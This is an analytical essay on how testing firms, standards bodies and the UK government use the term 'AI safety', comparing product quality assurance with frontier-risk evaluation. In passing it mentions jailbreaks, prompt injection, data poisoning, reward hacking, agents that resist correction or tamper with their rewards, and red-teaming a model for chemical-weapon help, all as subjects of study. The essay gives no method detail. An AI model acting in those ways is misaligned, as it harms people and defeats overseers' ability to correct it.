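# Commercial testing firms and the meaning of "AI safety" in public policy

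## What AI safety, assurance and quality testing mean

The term "AI safety" commonly refers to work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, but it covers very different activities. Some researchers use it to mean keeping control of machines more capable than the people who built them. A safety engineer is more likely to ask whether a system can injure somebody. A growing number of companies also use the term for checking that a customer-service chatbot gives correct answers and stays on topic.

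Product quality assurance, or product QA, checks whether a particular AI product works as intended for its users, including whether it is accurate, reliable and fair, protects privacy and stays on topic. It differs greatly from work on frontier risk, which is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Since 2023 several governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that study or test advanced AI. They work alongside standards organisations and testing vendors, the companies that sell testing, auditing, certification or monitoring of AI systems. All of these groups write about "AI safety", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Dated documents can show who widened the term and when, but it is harder to settle whether the wider meaning has helped or hurt work on frontier risk.

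### Three older uses of the word

Engineers were using the word "safety" before it was applied to AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint guide for people who write safety clauses in standards. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a definition taken from a 1986 vocabulary. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. A safe product therefore still carries some risk, and the tolerable level changes with technology,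 costs and public opinion.

Guide 51 tells drafters to distinguish the roles of quality and safety, though a standard may need quality requirements so that products consistently meet the safety requirements. It also discourages using "safe" and "safety" loosely as adjectives, because readers take them as a promise that no risk remains. Drafters should write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example. "AI safety" is a compound term, and according to the entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning can shift in such terms, either gradually, as in "product safety", or completely, as in "functional safety".

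Reliability is separate from safety. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, borrows the international definition of a reliable item as one that does what is required of it without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Under the definition it uses, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It lists "safe" as one of seven traits of trustworthy AI and puts accuracy and reliability under another, "valid and reliable". NIST is now revising the framework.

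A system can be reliable and still unsafe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrated this with a self-driving car. A system requirement states what the car is for, such as getting into the right lane in time for a turn. A safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time and still violate the second. Khlaaf objected that AI developers had come to equate safety with a system meeting its intent, which excused them from asking what harm the intent itself might do. She was criticising value alignment, the research on giving AI systems human goals, but her objection applies at least as strongly to a certificate that a product "works as intended". She was writing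 for Trail of Bits, a firm that sells security testing, so at least one vendor has argued in print for the narrow engineering meaning.

Security has two rival definitions. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish it from safety by intent, with safety dealing with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack. In their example, a checksum, a short number computed from a message's text, catches random transmission errors, but an attacker who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so protecting against attack takes a secret key. Khlaaf distinguishes the two by the direction of harm, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from the world. The definitions mostly agree, but they differ on misuse. Tricking a working model into helping with a weapon is a security matter for Lin and colleagues because it is deliberate,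 but a safety matter for Khlaaf because the system is used to harm the world. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) assesses AI companies' frontier safety frameworks against Guide 51 and concludes that they look more like security, since they enforce boundaries that developers draw and give no evidence of acceptable risk across the whole deployed system.

The research field called AI safety developed separately from all this. Lin and colleagues trace it to worries in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines with general intelligence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, name the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its originators. In their account, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned those worries into a technical programme of five problems: harmful side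 effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), oversight of systems too capable for people to check directly, safe exploration, and coping with data unlike the training data. That paper dealt with accidents of any size in real machine-learning systems, so the field has been concerned with both catastrophe and ordinary malfunction for a decade.

A third body of work deals with harms already happening. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as the study of fairness, accountability and transparency in deployed systems, and of whose interests those systems serve. A related field is "trust and safety", the online platforms' name for handling abuse, fraud and harmful content. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, its practitioners have also had trouble with the word "safety", because what counts as safe depends so much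 on context.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept 6,442 on either subject and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the camps. The sorting depends on keyword lists that the two compiled by hand. By the same measure, 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed, meaning they had written in both vocabularies.

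### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest account of how the word "safety" has spread. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described a tendency of harm-related concepts to widen. His best-known case is bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the term for deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. They later included acts that were unintended or happened only once, which Haslam calls vertical creep because the concept extends to milder cases. They also applied the term to adults at work and to behaviour online, which he calls horizontal creep because the concept extends to new kinds of cases.

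Fearnley and Habli use safety science as the starting point for showing creep in the meaning of "safety". Many writers treat AI safety as an offshoot of that field, its definition of safety already underlies industrial standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, and its practitioners broadly agree on what the word means. By this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Discrimination and damage to democracy were at most secondary concerns.

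Fearnley and Habli find two horizontal extensions of that baseline. The first is systemic injustice. The discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit included bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess, and the British AI Safety Institute counted effects on democracy and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition. The second extension is existential risk, the prospect that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future. Fearnley and Habli consider this a new kind of risk because it concerns human agency and the capacity to create value, as well as physical harm.

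The threshold for what counts as a health harm has dropped from trauma to distress, which is an example of vertical creep. Researchers now propose safety tests for effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, and safety benchmarks for chatbots cover offensive language and sexual content.

Fearnley and Habli attribute most of this widening of the term to the technology, because chatbots that hold personal conversations with millions of people can do kinds of harm that a nuclear plant's control system could not. They accept that politics also plays a part. They quote governments, institutes, AI companies, campaigners and academics as widening the term, but no testing vendors. The new meanings they identify also don't include plain accuracy. Their account therefore leaves open whether, or how, product QA came to be included in the term.

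Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the broader meaning of "safety" is good or bad. Assessors who look for more kinds of harm may find more, and anyone arguing that a system is safe now has to specify which harms the argument covers. But the philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 summit that the word had stretched to "pretty much all values under the sun", and Fearnley and Habli concede that such a broad concept could become useless in practice. They also warn of safetywashing, where a developer presents ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

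The weak point in Fearnley and Habli's paper is its baseline. Existential risk is a late addition to safety science, and stretches the word "safety" as much as algorithmic bias does, but it was part of AI safety research from the beginning, before fairness and wellbeing were added. Somebody who came to the subject through trust and safety would find both the engineers' use of the word and that of philosophers of extinction a little strange. Fearnley and Habli concede in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, not only tracing one concept over time. They also don't count uses of the word year by year. Their paper is convincing on how much "safety" now covers, but much less so on the order in which those topics were added.

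### Two arguments for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say in *What Is AI Safety?* that the phrase "AI safety" has been understood to concern catastrophe for as long as it has existed. They support this with one quotation from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, though the chronology in Lin and colleagues also suggests it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject this older reading in favour of a definition they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many researchers accept this definition when asked, but then behave as if only catastrophes counted, or only engineering methods.

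Their method is conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept it would be best to have. A good concept of AI safety should explain why its central projects belong together and help to reduce harm. On explanation, they note that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the contents of its training text, so a boundary between the two hides their shared cause. On harm reduction, they argue that restricting the field to future catastrophe pushes aside useful work on present systems and keeps the people who do it out of policy discussions.

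In response to the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophic risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it promised to prevent the most harm, though they suspect it would not. Their answer depends on funders and officials comparing projects by the harm they would prevent, which labelling a budget line "safety" does not guarantee. Under their definition, checking a chatbot for errors that cost customers money would count as safety work, but checking that it sounds friendly and stays on brand would count only if somebody could identify a harm it would prevent.

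In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed the contents of AI safety research. They searched two large indexes of papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" together with any word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then narrowed the results with terms for the stages of a system's life. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers.

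Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers under eight types of risk. The largest group, "noise and outliers", covered models that misclassify when data are corrupted, mislabelled or unusual. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers directly about existential risk, along with work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research continues ordinary work on technological safety and that the public is wrong to see it as a campaign against extinction, though they say existential risk still deserves study.

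The search terms helped to produce that result. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, and a search for it brings in a great deal of work on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discarded papers whose stated motivation included no clear need for safe AI, which weakens this objection. They acknowledge that they largely left out preprints and entirely left out the online forums where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. They also excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one narrow domain, which would remove most studies of a particular product. The review therefore shows that academic "AI safety" included plenty of reliability research before the first safety institutes opened, but it cannot show whether the field also included testing of finished commercial products.

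### Assurance, certification and accreditation

Policy documents often avoid the dispute over what "AI safety" means by using the word "assurance" instead. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation, which for AI is trustworthiness. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, gives a similar definition, in which assurance yields "justified confidence" that a system operates in a trustworthy way and as claimed. Neither definition specifies which property is being assured. One can assure that a lending model treats applicants fairly, or that a frontier model will not help with a weapon, and the British guidance mentions both frontier models and everyday products.

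An audit is one tool of assurance. NTIA reserves the term "audit" for independent evaluations, which can be limited to checking the developer's own claims.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a standard. The Swiss government's *Accreditation and certification* (kmu.admin.ch) explains that certification can cover a product, process, system or person. Accreditation is a formal statement that the certifying or testing body is itself competent. For example, if a testing firm certifies a bank's software, a national accreditation body may have checked the firm. Accreditation is optional in many fields, and ISO advises that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one. ISO writes standards, but other organisations issue the certificates.

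### A chatbot and a weapons maker

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model the bank rents from an AI developer. The chatbot quotes a customer 4.5% on a savings account when the true rate is 3.5%. Elsewhere, someone using the same model without the bank's software gets real help in making a chemical weapon.

To catch the wrong rate, the bank's own staff or a hired firm would do application testing, which tests the finished product, including the model, the bank's instructions, its rate database and its filters. They would collect questions that customers ask, put them to the chatbot and compare the answers with the official rates. Vendors sell this kind of service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes one from the British Standards Institution that independently verifies whether an AI system performs as intended.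 The chatbot passes if its error rate is below a limit that the bank or its regulator has chosen. If testers draw 3,000 questions at random and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot gets fewer than about one in 1,000 such questions wrong.

NIST would classify the wrong interest rate as a problem of accuracy and reliability. It may also be a safety failure, depending on the definition. The interest a customer loses does not fit easily under Guide 51's "damage to property", but Khlaaf at one point includes "monetary assets" among the things that safety protects.

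The chemical weapon case calls for model testing, which examines the general-purpose model by itself. The testers would be the developer's own staff, a safety institute or a specialist evaluator, with chemists on hand to judge whether the answers would work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the ability to produce instructions for dangerous compounds as a typical subject of safety evaluation, and they describe red-teaming, in which testers pose as ill-intentioned users. The model passes if skilled and persistent testers fail to get useful help. Testing a random sample of questions gives little assurance, because an attacker chooses the questions and may need only one good answer. Accurate answers count against the model in this test, because a correct recipe would help the attacker.

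A result on one test is a poor guide to the result on the other. A chatbot that refuses every question not about banking gets a perfect score for staying on topic, but the underlying model still knows as much chemistry as before. A model that never helps a poisoner may still be very bad at answering questions about interest rates. Guide 51 defines risk as probability combined with severity, so both failures fit on one scale, but they would be very far apart. A buyer cannot tell from a label reading "tested for safety" which failure the testers looked for.

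### Reading a policy text

Readers can ask the same four questions of a law, an institute's mandate or a vendor's brochure to find out what such a label leaves out.

1. Which harms does the text list? Wrong answers, unfair treatment and toxic weapons may all stand in the same list, and the order and the space given to each can be telling.
2. What object does somebody test: a model, a finished application, or a company's procedures?
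3. What counts as passing? It could be a score, a limit on errors, a failed attack or a complete set of paperwork.
4. Who wrote the text, or asked for it?

Authorship is the hardest to establish, and any claim that vendors changed the meaning of "AI safety" depends on it. Shared phrases in a vendor's brochure and a government paper prove little, because the vendor may have copied the government, or both may have copied an ISO standard. A phrase that is missing from a draft but appears in a company's later submission and then in the final version would be better evidence. So would signs of direct authorship, such as a vendor's employee on the drafting committee or a footnote crediting the company.

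A footnote in NTIA's glossary cites a comment from Trail of Bits for the idea that an audit may simply verify claims, and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI auditing, on the value of external audits. This vendor contribution is traceable but modest, since the same note also cites the non-profit Data & Society, and for "assurance" itself NTIA credits MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and a British government body. A citation proves that officials read a company's wording and found it useful, but one would need earlier drafts or an official's own account to prove that they would have written something else without it.

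## What testing companies sell as AI safety

Testing vendors rarely define "AI safety", but they publish lists of what their products check. This section compares the headings that ten companies of four types put above those lists. Advai, Holistic AI and Giskard are specialist testers. Robust Intelligence (which Cisco bought in 2024), Adversa AI and Mindgard attack AI systems to find weaknesses, or sell guardrails, which are filters that block bad inputs and outputs while a product runs. Intertek and DNV are general inspection companies. Credo AI and FairNow sell governance software, which helps businesses track their AI systems and the rules that apply to them.

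The selection leans towards firms that public bodies list or work with, because these firms' wording is the most likely to have reached a policy text. It cannot show how common any usage is. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 500 companies selling AI assurance in the UK alone. Marketing copy shows how a firm wants buyers to see it, which may differ from what its engineers do under contract. The evidence is thinnest for DNV and Credo AI, with only one statement each.

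### What the firms put under the word

Intertek is the clearest example of a testing company selling quality assurance as AI safety. In June 2025 it launched a programme called AI², divided into Governed, Transparent, Secure and Safe AI (Intertek, 2025). Governed AI sets up management systems and prepares clients for the EU's AI Act, Transparent AI produces technical documentation, and Secure AI includes red-teaming and threat monitoring. Safe AI covers testing and validation, data quality, independent verification of performance, and the detection and reduction of bias, almost all of which is ordinary product quality assurance. In a March 2026 article for executives, Intertek itself calls much the same work "AI quality assurance" and uses "safety" mostly for failures that could hurt somebody (Intertek, 2026).

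Giskard and Holistic AI also count factual errors as safety problems. Giskard's *AI Red Teaming* offers to find "safety & security breaches", and the first breach on its list is hallucination, a model's confident statement of something false. Holistic AI promises on Microsoft's online marketplace to prevent hallucinations and toxic language, which it describes as blocking "safety issues".

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". It lists 25 kinds of harmful content. One group includes an entry for profanity and a single entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list also includes hallucination and unauthorised financial advice, so Cisco would count the bank chatbot's misquoted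 savings rate as a safety failure, and the list does not rank that failure below the weapons recipe.

Other firms use the word more narrowly or do without it. Advai separates safety (whether the AI could cause unforeseen harm) from performance (whether it works as expected) and security (whether attackers can manipulate it). In a statement on joining the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government backs, DNV tied trustworthy AI to "safeguarding life, property, and the environment", which is very close to Guide 51. Adversa AI said when announcing an award that its approach to AI safety went beyond "theoretical alignment" to testing systems under attack. The OECD's *Mindgard*, an entry in an international catalogue of AI tools, describes the company purely in terms of security. Credo AI told the Singapore foundation about "trustworthy AI", and FairNow told it about trust and compliance.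 FairNow's case studies in *Document type*, a GOV.UK index, mostly concern bias.

One early use of the label came from a government. In September 2023 the UK government published a case study in which Holistic AI described its audits under five headings: bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability. The word "safety" appears only where the company matches its audit to the government's regulatory principles and lists its robustness test under "Safety, Security & Robustness".

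| Company | What it checks | What it calls "safety" | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Performance, jailbreaks, data leaks, toxicity, bias, drift | Unforeseen harm | Not in the current product; earlier government work |
| Holistic AI | Bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness, explainability, hallucination | Hallucination and toxicity; robustness under a government heading | None stated |
| Giskard | Hallucination, hostile prompts, disclosure, harmful content, stereotypes | The whole list, jointly with "security" | None stated |
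| Robust Intelligence, now Cisco (Chang and colleagues) | Attacks on models and agents; 25 kinds of content | Ethics, reliability, fairness and harmful content | Weapons and malware, as content to block |
| Adversa AI | Hostile prompts, model manipulation, unsafe agent behaviour | Behaviour under attack | None stated |
| Mindgard | Security weaknesses in models and agents | Nothing | None stated |
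| Intertek | Management systems, documents, security, performance, bias | Validation, data quality, performance, bias | None stated |
| DNV | Testing and assurance in general | Protection of life, property and the environment | None stated |
| Credo AI | Governance and testing tools | Nothing | None stated |
| FairNow | Bias in chatbots and hiring, compliance | Nothing | None stated |

Four of the ten companies (Holistic AI, Giskard, Cisco and Intertek) count plain accuracy or reliability as part of safety. Fearnley and Habli did not find this usage among the governments, institutes and academics they quoted, so the sales material goes further on this point. But the clearest dated examples, from Intertek and Cisco, are from 2025, too late to have started the widening that Fearnley and Habli describe at the 2023 summit.

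### From reliability to security

Several of these firms sold the same checks before they used the word "safety". Robust Intelligence's *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, an early page from its website, describes the company's AI Firewall as software that learns a model's weaknesses and protects it "from making mistakes". SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that the firewall detected accuracy problems in models already in use, and that the company also sold software to speed up reliability tests.

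By January 2024, Robust Intelligence had turned its attention to attackers. A company post (Robust Intelligence, 2024) cited a survey in which 48% of chief information security officers named AI security as their most acute problem. Those officers have budgets, which probably gave the start-up enough reason to describe its product in their terms. Cisco completed its purchase of the company that September. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) presented the deal as a response to threats such as prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in a model's input), data poisoning and jailbreaks. Cisco now credits the start-up with "pioneering the AI security category" and lists the AI Firewall, once a guard against mistakes, among its innovations.

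Robust Intelligence's move to security therefore began before its sale to Cisco. Cisco might have had some influence earlier, because it was already an investor, according to SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*. But Giskard made a similar move without a takeover, which makes that explanation less necessary. *Quality Assurance for AI*, in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, describes a project of 2023 and 2024 in which Giskard automated quality testing. Numeum's *Giskard*, an entry in a French trade directory, listed "Quality, Security & Compliance" in October 2024 and an "AI Red Teaming & LLM Security Platform" by July 2026. The product still looks for hallucinations, which Giskard's *Continuous Red Teaming* classes as vulnerabilities.

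Advai started with safety and has since moved towards assurance. In May 2024, Edinburgh University's supercomputing centre, EPCC, announced that its hardware would power Advai's "world-leading AI safety technology" (EPCC 2024). FinTech Connect's *Advai*, a trade-fair listing from July 2026, calls the firm an AI assurance company that measures performance, security, robustness and bias.

Cisco kept the word "safety" after buying Robust Intelligence. When it launched AI Defense, which builds on Robust Intelligence's work, it promised to detect "safety and security concerns", and in February 2026 it matched the product to its own new framework. Red Hat, a business software company that sells more than security, has kept the word more firmly. It bought Chatterbox Labs, another AI testing firm, and in a May 2026 post, *Building trust through AI red teaming*, it sells automated attacks and filters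 as "AI safety as code". Two purchases are very few to generalise from, but in both, the buyer's existing customers seem to explain the wording at least as well as any change in the tests.

### Who pays for a test

The company being tested usually pays for the test. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, call this arrangement second-party assurance because the tester has a contract with the client. A third party, in their strict sense, has no such contract. The interviewees agreed on the purpose of assurance but described no coherent set of activities that make it up. No professional rule specifies what a test must include, so the client and the tester set its scope in their contract. Holistic AI's audit clients, for example, choose whether the audit covers one category of risk or several.

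Clients choose tests according to what they stand to lose. Laws such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring software created some of the early demand. Groves and colleagues expected deregulation to weaken that motive and make reputation, customers' trust and investors' confidence more important. A Holistic AI sales presentation leads with fines of €35 million and with unmanaged risks "costing businesses millions". Intertek's 2026 article is about winning sales as much as avoiding losses. It says that large buyers now ask suppliers how they validate performance, and that suppliers with documentation get through procurement faster.

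Suppose the bank's faulty chatbot overstates the savings rate by one percentage point to 2,000 customers with £10,000 each, and the bank has to honour the promise for a year. The mistake costs it £200,000. If a test would cut the chance of such a mistake from 20% to 5%, the bank should be willing to pay up to £30,000 for it, before counting fines or bad press.

The same bank would gain almost nothing from testing whether the underlying model can help make a chemical weapon. The victims would mostly be strangers, and an attacker could rent the model elsewhere. If the result were alarming, the bank could switch suppliers but could not retrain the model. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and buyers seldom pay to measure externalities.

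The bank does care whether its chatbot prints the recipe, because a screenshot would embarrass the bank. This is why vendors test for jailbreaks and Cisco's list includes weapons. But a filter that blocks the answer is enough for the bank.

Limited access is the other obstacle to testing for dangerous capabilities. Giskard's platform is a black-box tool that sends questions to the finished chatbot and checks the replies, whichever model the chatbot uses. This is convenient for the client and good enough for catching a wrong interest rate. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities would want to question the model without the bank's instructions and filters, and perhaps without the developer's safeguards. Only the developer can allow testing without those safeguards. The tester would also need permission to seek answers that nobody should publish.

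Commercial firms may still have the skill to test frontier models. HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming competitions, told the AI Verify Foundation that every frontier AI lab had used its research. In October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the forerunner of the UK's safety institute, named Advai as a partner alongside organizations such as the Center for AI Safety and RAND. The Taskforce evaluated risks from the most capable models, but it did not say what Advai did for it. ISG's *Advai*, a directory entry, credits the company with having "led AI safety initiatives" for the institute. Advai now tests software for banks and insurers, so which risks get tested seems to depend more on the client than on the tester's expertise.

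### From the vendor to the official text

The most direct way for a testing company to influence policy is to write the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST guide to attacks on machine learning by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, has four named authors, two of whom worked for Robust Intelligence. The company advertised this in January 2024. The next edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists the same two as Cisco employees, alongside staff of the British and American safety institutes. This is good evidence of influence, but only on the vocabulary of security, because the guide classifies attacks and the defences against them. Cisco later compared its own framework with the NIST guide and others on seven dimensions. It rated its own framework as having full coverage on all seven and the NIST guide as having full coverage on one.

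Testing companies can also influence the meaning of "safety" through standards committees. Giskard says it is a working member of the groups writing AI standards at AFNOR, the French standards body, at the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and at ISO. It has also received public money, including €3 million from the European Commission in 2023, according to Giskard's *History, Vision & Values*. The project report in the Commission's database lists "advocating for supportive regulatory frameworks", specifically laws and standards, among the things the product needs to succeed. This establishes that Giskard had a motive and an opportunity to change the meaning of "safety", but showing that it did so would require a clause that it drafted. Adversa AI similarly tells customers that its platform maps its tests to frameworks "its team helps develop".

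Case studies on official websites seem to benefit the vendor more than they shape policy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government unit, opened a portfolio of assurance techniques with the trade association techUK in June 2023. CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) invited companies to submit entries and stated that inclusion was not an endorsement. Three months later, Holistic AI announced that the government had "accepted" five of its tools. Its sales presentation calls the company one of the "First AI Auditing Partners of the UK Government". Consultation responses have had little visible effect beyond mentions such as the NTIA footnote that cites Trail of Bits and Holistic AI.

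Advai's work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, brings a vendor closer to the making of official guidance. Advai is the technical partner for the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, which is for firms with a mature prototype that they want to bring to market soon. Firms go through discovery, a review of their evaluation plan, and then testing. FCA (2025) named seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, with uses such as debt resolution and complaints handling. FCA (2026) added eight more, including Barclays and UBS, with uses that included payments by AI agents and detecting money laundering.

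The scheme does not test foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath these products. Towers (2026), who runs the FCA's data science department, explained in *AI Live Testing* that it examines the whole system: the model, its setting, the people overseeing it, and the controls on its inputs and outputs. He argued that the risks of an AI use can only be understood in context. This is sensible for a savings chatbot and a reasonable limit for a regulator of financial firms. But it is wrong as a general claim, because a model that can help someone commit a poisoning is dangerous regardless of which bank uses it.

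The FCA uses "safe" in two senses in its announcements. Firms test "in a safe place", which refers to the conditions of the trial, and build "safe and responsible AI", which refers to the product. Both announcements include the same description of Advai, with the promise that clients can "deploy AI safely and confidently at scale". The description reads like the company's own copy, but the FCA does not say who wrote it. The FCA also talks about "safe and responsible" AI in its own voice.

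The FCA planned to publish a report on good and poor practice later in 2026 and an evaluation of the second group in early 2027. It has said it will rely on existing rules rather than add new ones for AI, so firms are likely to treat the practice report as guidance. If the checks recommended in that report match those on Advai's platform, the FCA's drafts would show whether the FCA or Advai wrote them first.

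## The United Kingdom: an assurance market beside a frontier institute

The British government promotes companies that test AI products, and it also tests frontier models itself. From 2023 until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for both. One DSIT programme tried to build a market in AI assurance, most of which is product quality assurance. The other was the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which studies frontier risk. The programmes had different aims but shared ministers, press releases and, for a while, the word "safety". If testing vendors changed what British officials meant by "safety", the change should be visible here.

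### The assurance market in 2024

The assurance programme started first. In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which later opened the portfolio of vendors' case studies, published a roadmap for an assurance industry. The centre was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and in 2024 it published the *Introduction to AI assurance*, a business guide to assurance methods and technical standards.

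DSIT published the first survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, in November 2024. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the market's size. Another firm, DG Cities, surveyed 1,347 business leaders online across seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders in self-driving vehicles, financial services and recruitment. A third, Thinks Strategy and Consulting, held focus groups with 35 members of the public.

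The study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (what firms produce, less the cost of what they buy in). These figures cover far more than testing vendors. Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, and they contribute £0.36 billion of the gross value added. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified businesses and 33 use AI and assure it in-house. The count excludes charities, universities and other research bodies because they do not sell services.

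Developers are therefore the largest group of suppliers as well as important customers. DSIT considered this a weakness because people in the focus groups said they would not trust assurance only from a profit-seeking developer. An earlier government study found 17 specialised firms in 2023. DSIT took the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth, although the two studies may also have defined this new industry differently.

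According to the economic analysis, most buyers want assurance to protect their reputations, much like the bank with the savings chatbot. DSIT also reported that familiarity with assurance methods in British industry was 98% for risk assessments, 94% for performance testing and compliance audits, 62% for bias audits and 35% for red teaming. These figures cover recognition, not purchases, and may overstate even that, since few managers would admit to not knowing what performance testing is. Even so, British industry was much more familiar with ordinary quality control methods than with red teaming, the method frontier evaluators rely on most.

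The interviewees rarely described this work as "AI safety". People in finance preferred "risk management" and "governance", and recruiters were more familiar with "ethical AI". People in the self-driving vehicle industry did talk about safety, but in the engineering sense, and one developer asked "what does 'safe' actually mean?" DSIT concluded that the lack of common terms was holding back trade. It planned a terminology tool with NIST and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute.

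DSIT explained assurance to the press in terms close to a definition of product QA. In *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, a press release issued the same day as the study, it said that assurance makes sure AI systems "work as intended", with a particular focus on fairness, transparency and privacy.

DSIT warned that Britain had no system for checking that assurance tools could find and reduce harm. It cited the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, which had assessed a set of AI governance tools and found that about 38% of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics that could result in harm. The UK government repeated the figure in its September 2025 roadmap, writing that as many as 38% of governance tools "may utilise" such metrics. The new wording is stronger in one way, because a tool can mention a bad metric without using it.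 It also extends a finding about the tools the Forum assessed to governance tools in general.

### From £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion

The 2024 study projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, the 2025 roadmap projected more than £18.8 billion. Both documents start from the same 524 firms and the same £1.01 billion, so the higher projection comes from different assumptions about the future.

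The lower figure assumes that the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its present barriers remain. That works out at 18% to 19% a year from 2024. The higher figure, £18.8 billion, implies growth of about 30% a year and applies only if "barriers to widespread AI adoption" come down. DSIT treats assurance as a derivative product, with demand that depends on how many organisations use AI, so the £18.8 billion is largely a forecast of AI use. The roadmap does not show the calculation, but it lists the economic analysis of the market among its sources, so the number may be a more optimistic scenario from that analysis.

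People have quoted both figures loosely. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in his foreword to the 2024 study that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", but the study projected that amount if the existing trend simply continued. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), projects a market of nearly £20 billion by 2030, five years earlier than the roadmap does.

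### What the roadmap paid for

The roadmap considered raising the quality of assurance by certifying the people who do it, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people because technical standards were still too few and too new for the other two options, and certifying a method too early might suggest a consensus that did not exist. The plan did not include certifying AI products, so it would not create an official "safe" label for chatbots.

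A consortium launched in June 2026 is helping to develop the new profession. It is chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills practitioners need, and map the information they need from clients. Even describing the skills will be hard, because Groves and colleagues found no agreed set of activities in assurance.

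The trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group, which gives companies that build assurance tools a formal say in what good assurance involves. techUK describes assurance as checking whether AI systems behave "safely, fairly, and as intended". If vendors come to influence official British wording, this consortium is a likely place for it to happen, so its drafts would be worth comparing with its members' brochures.

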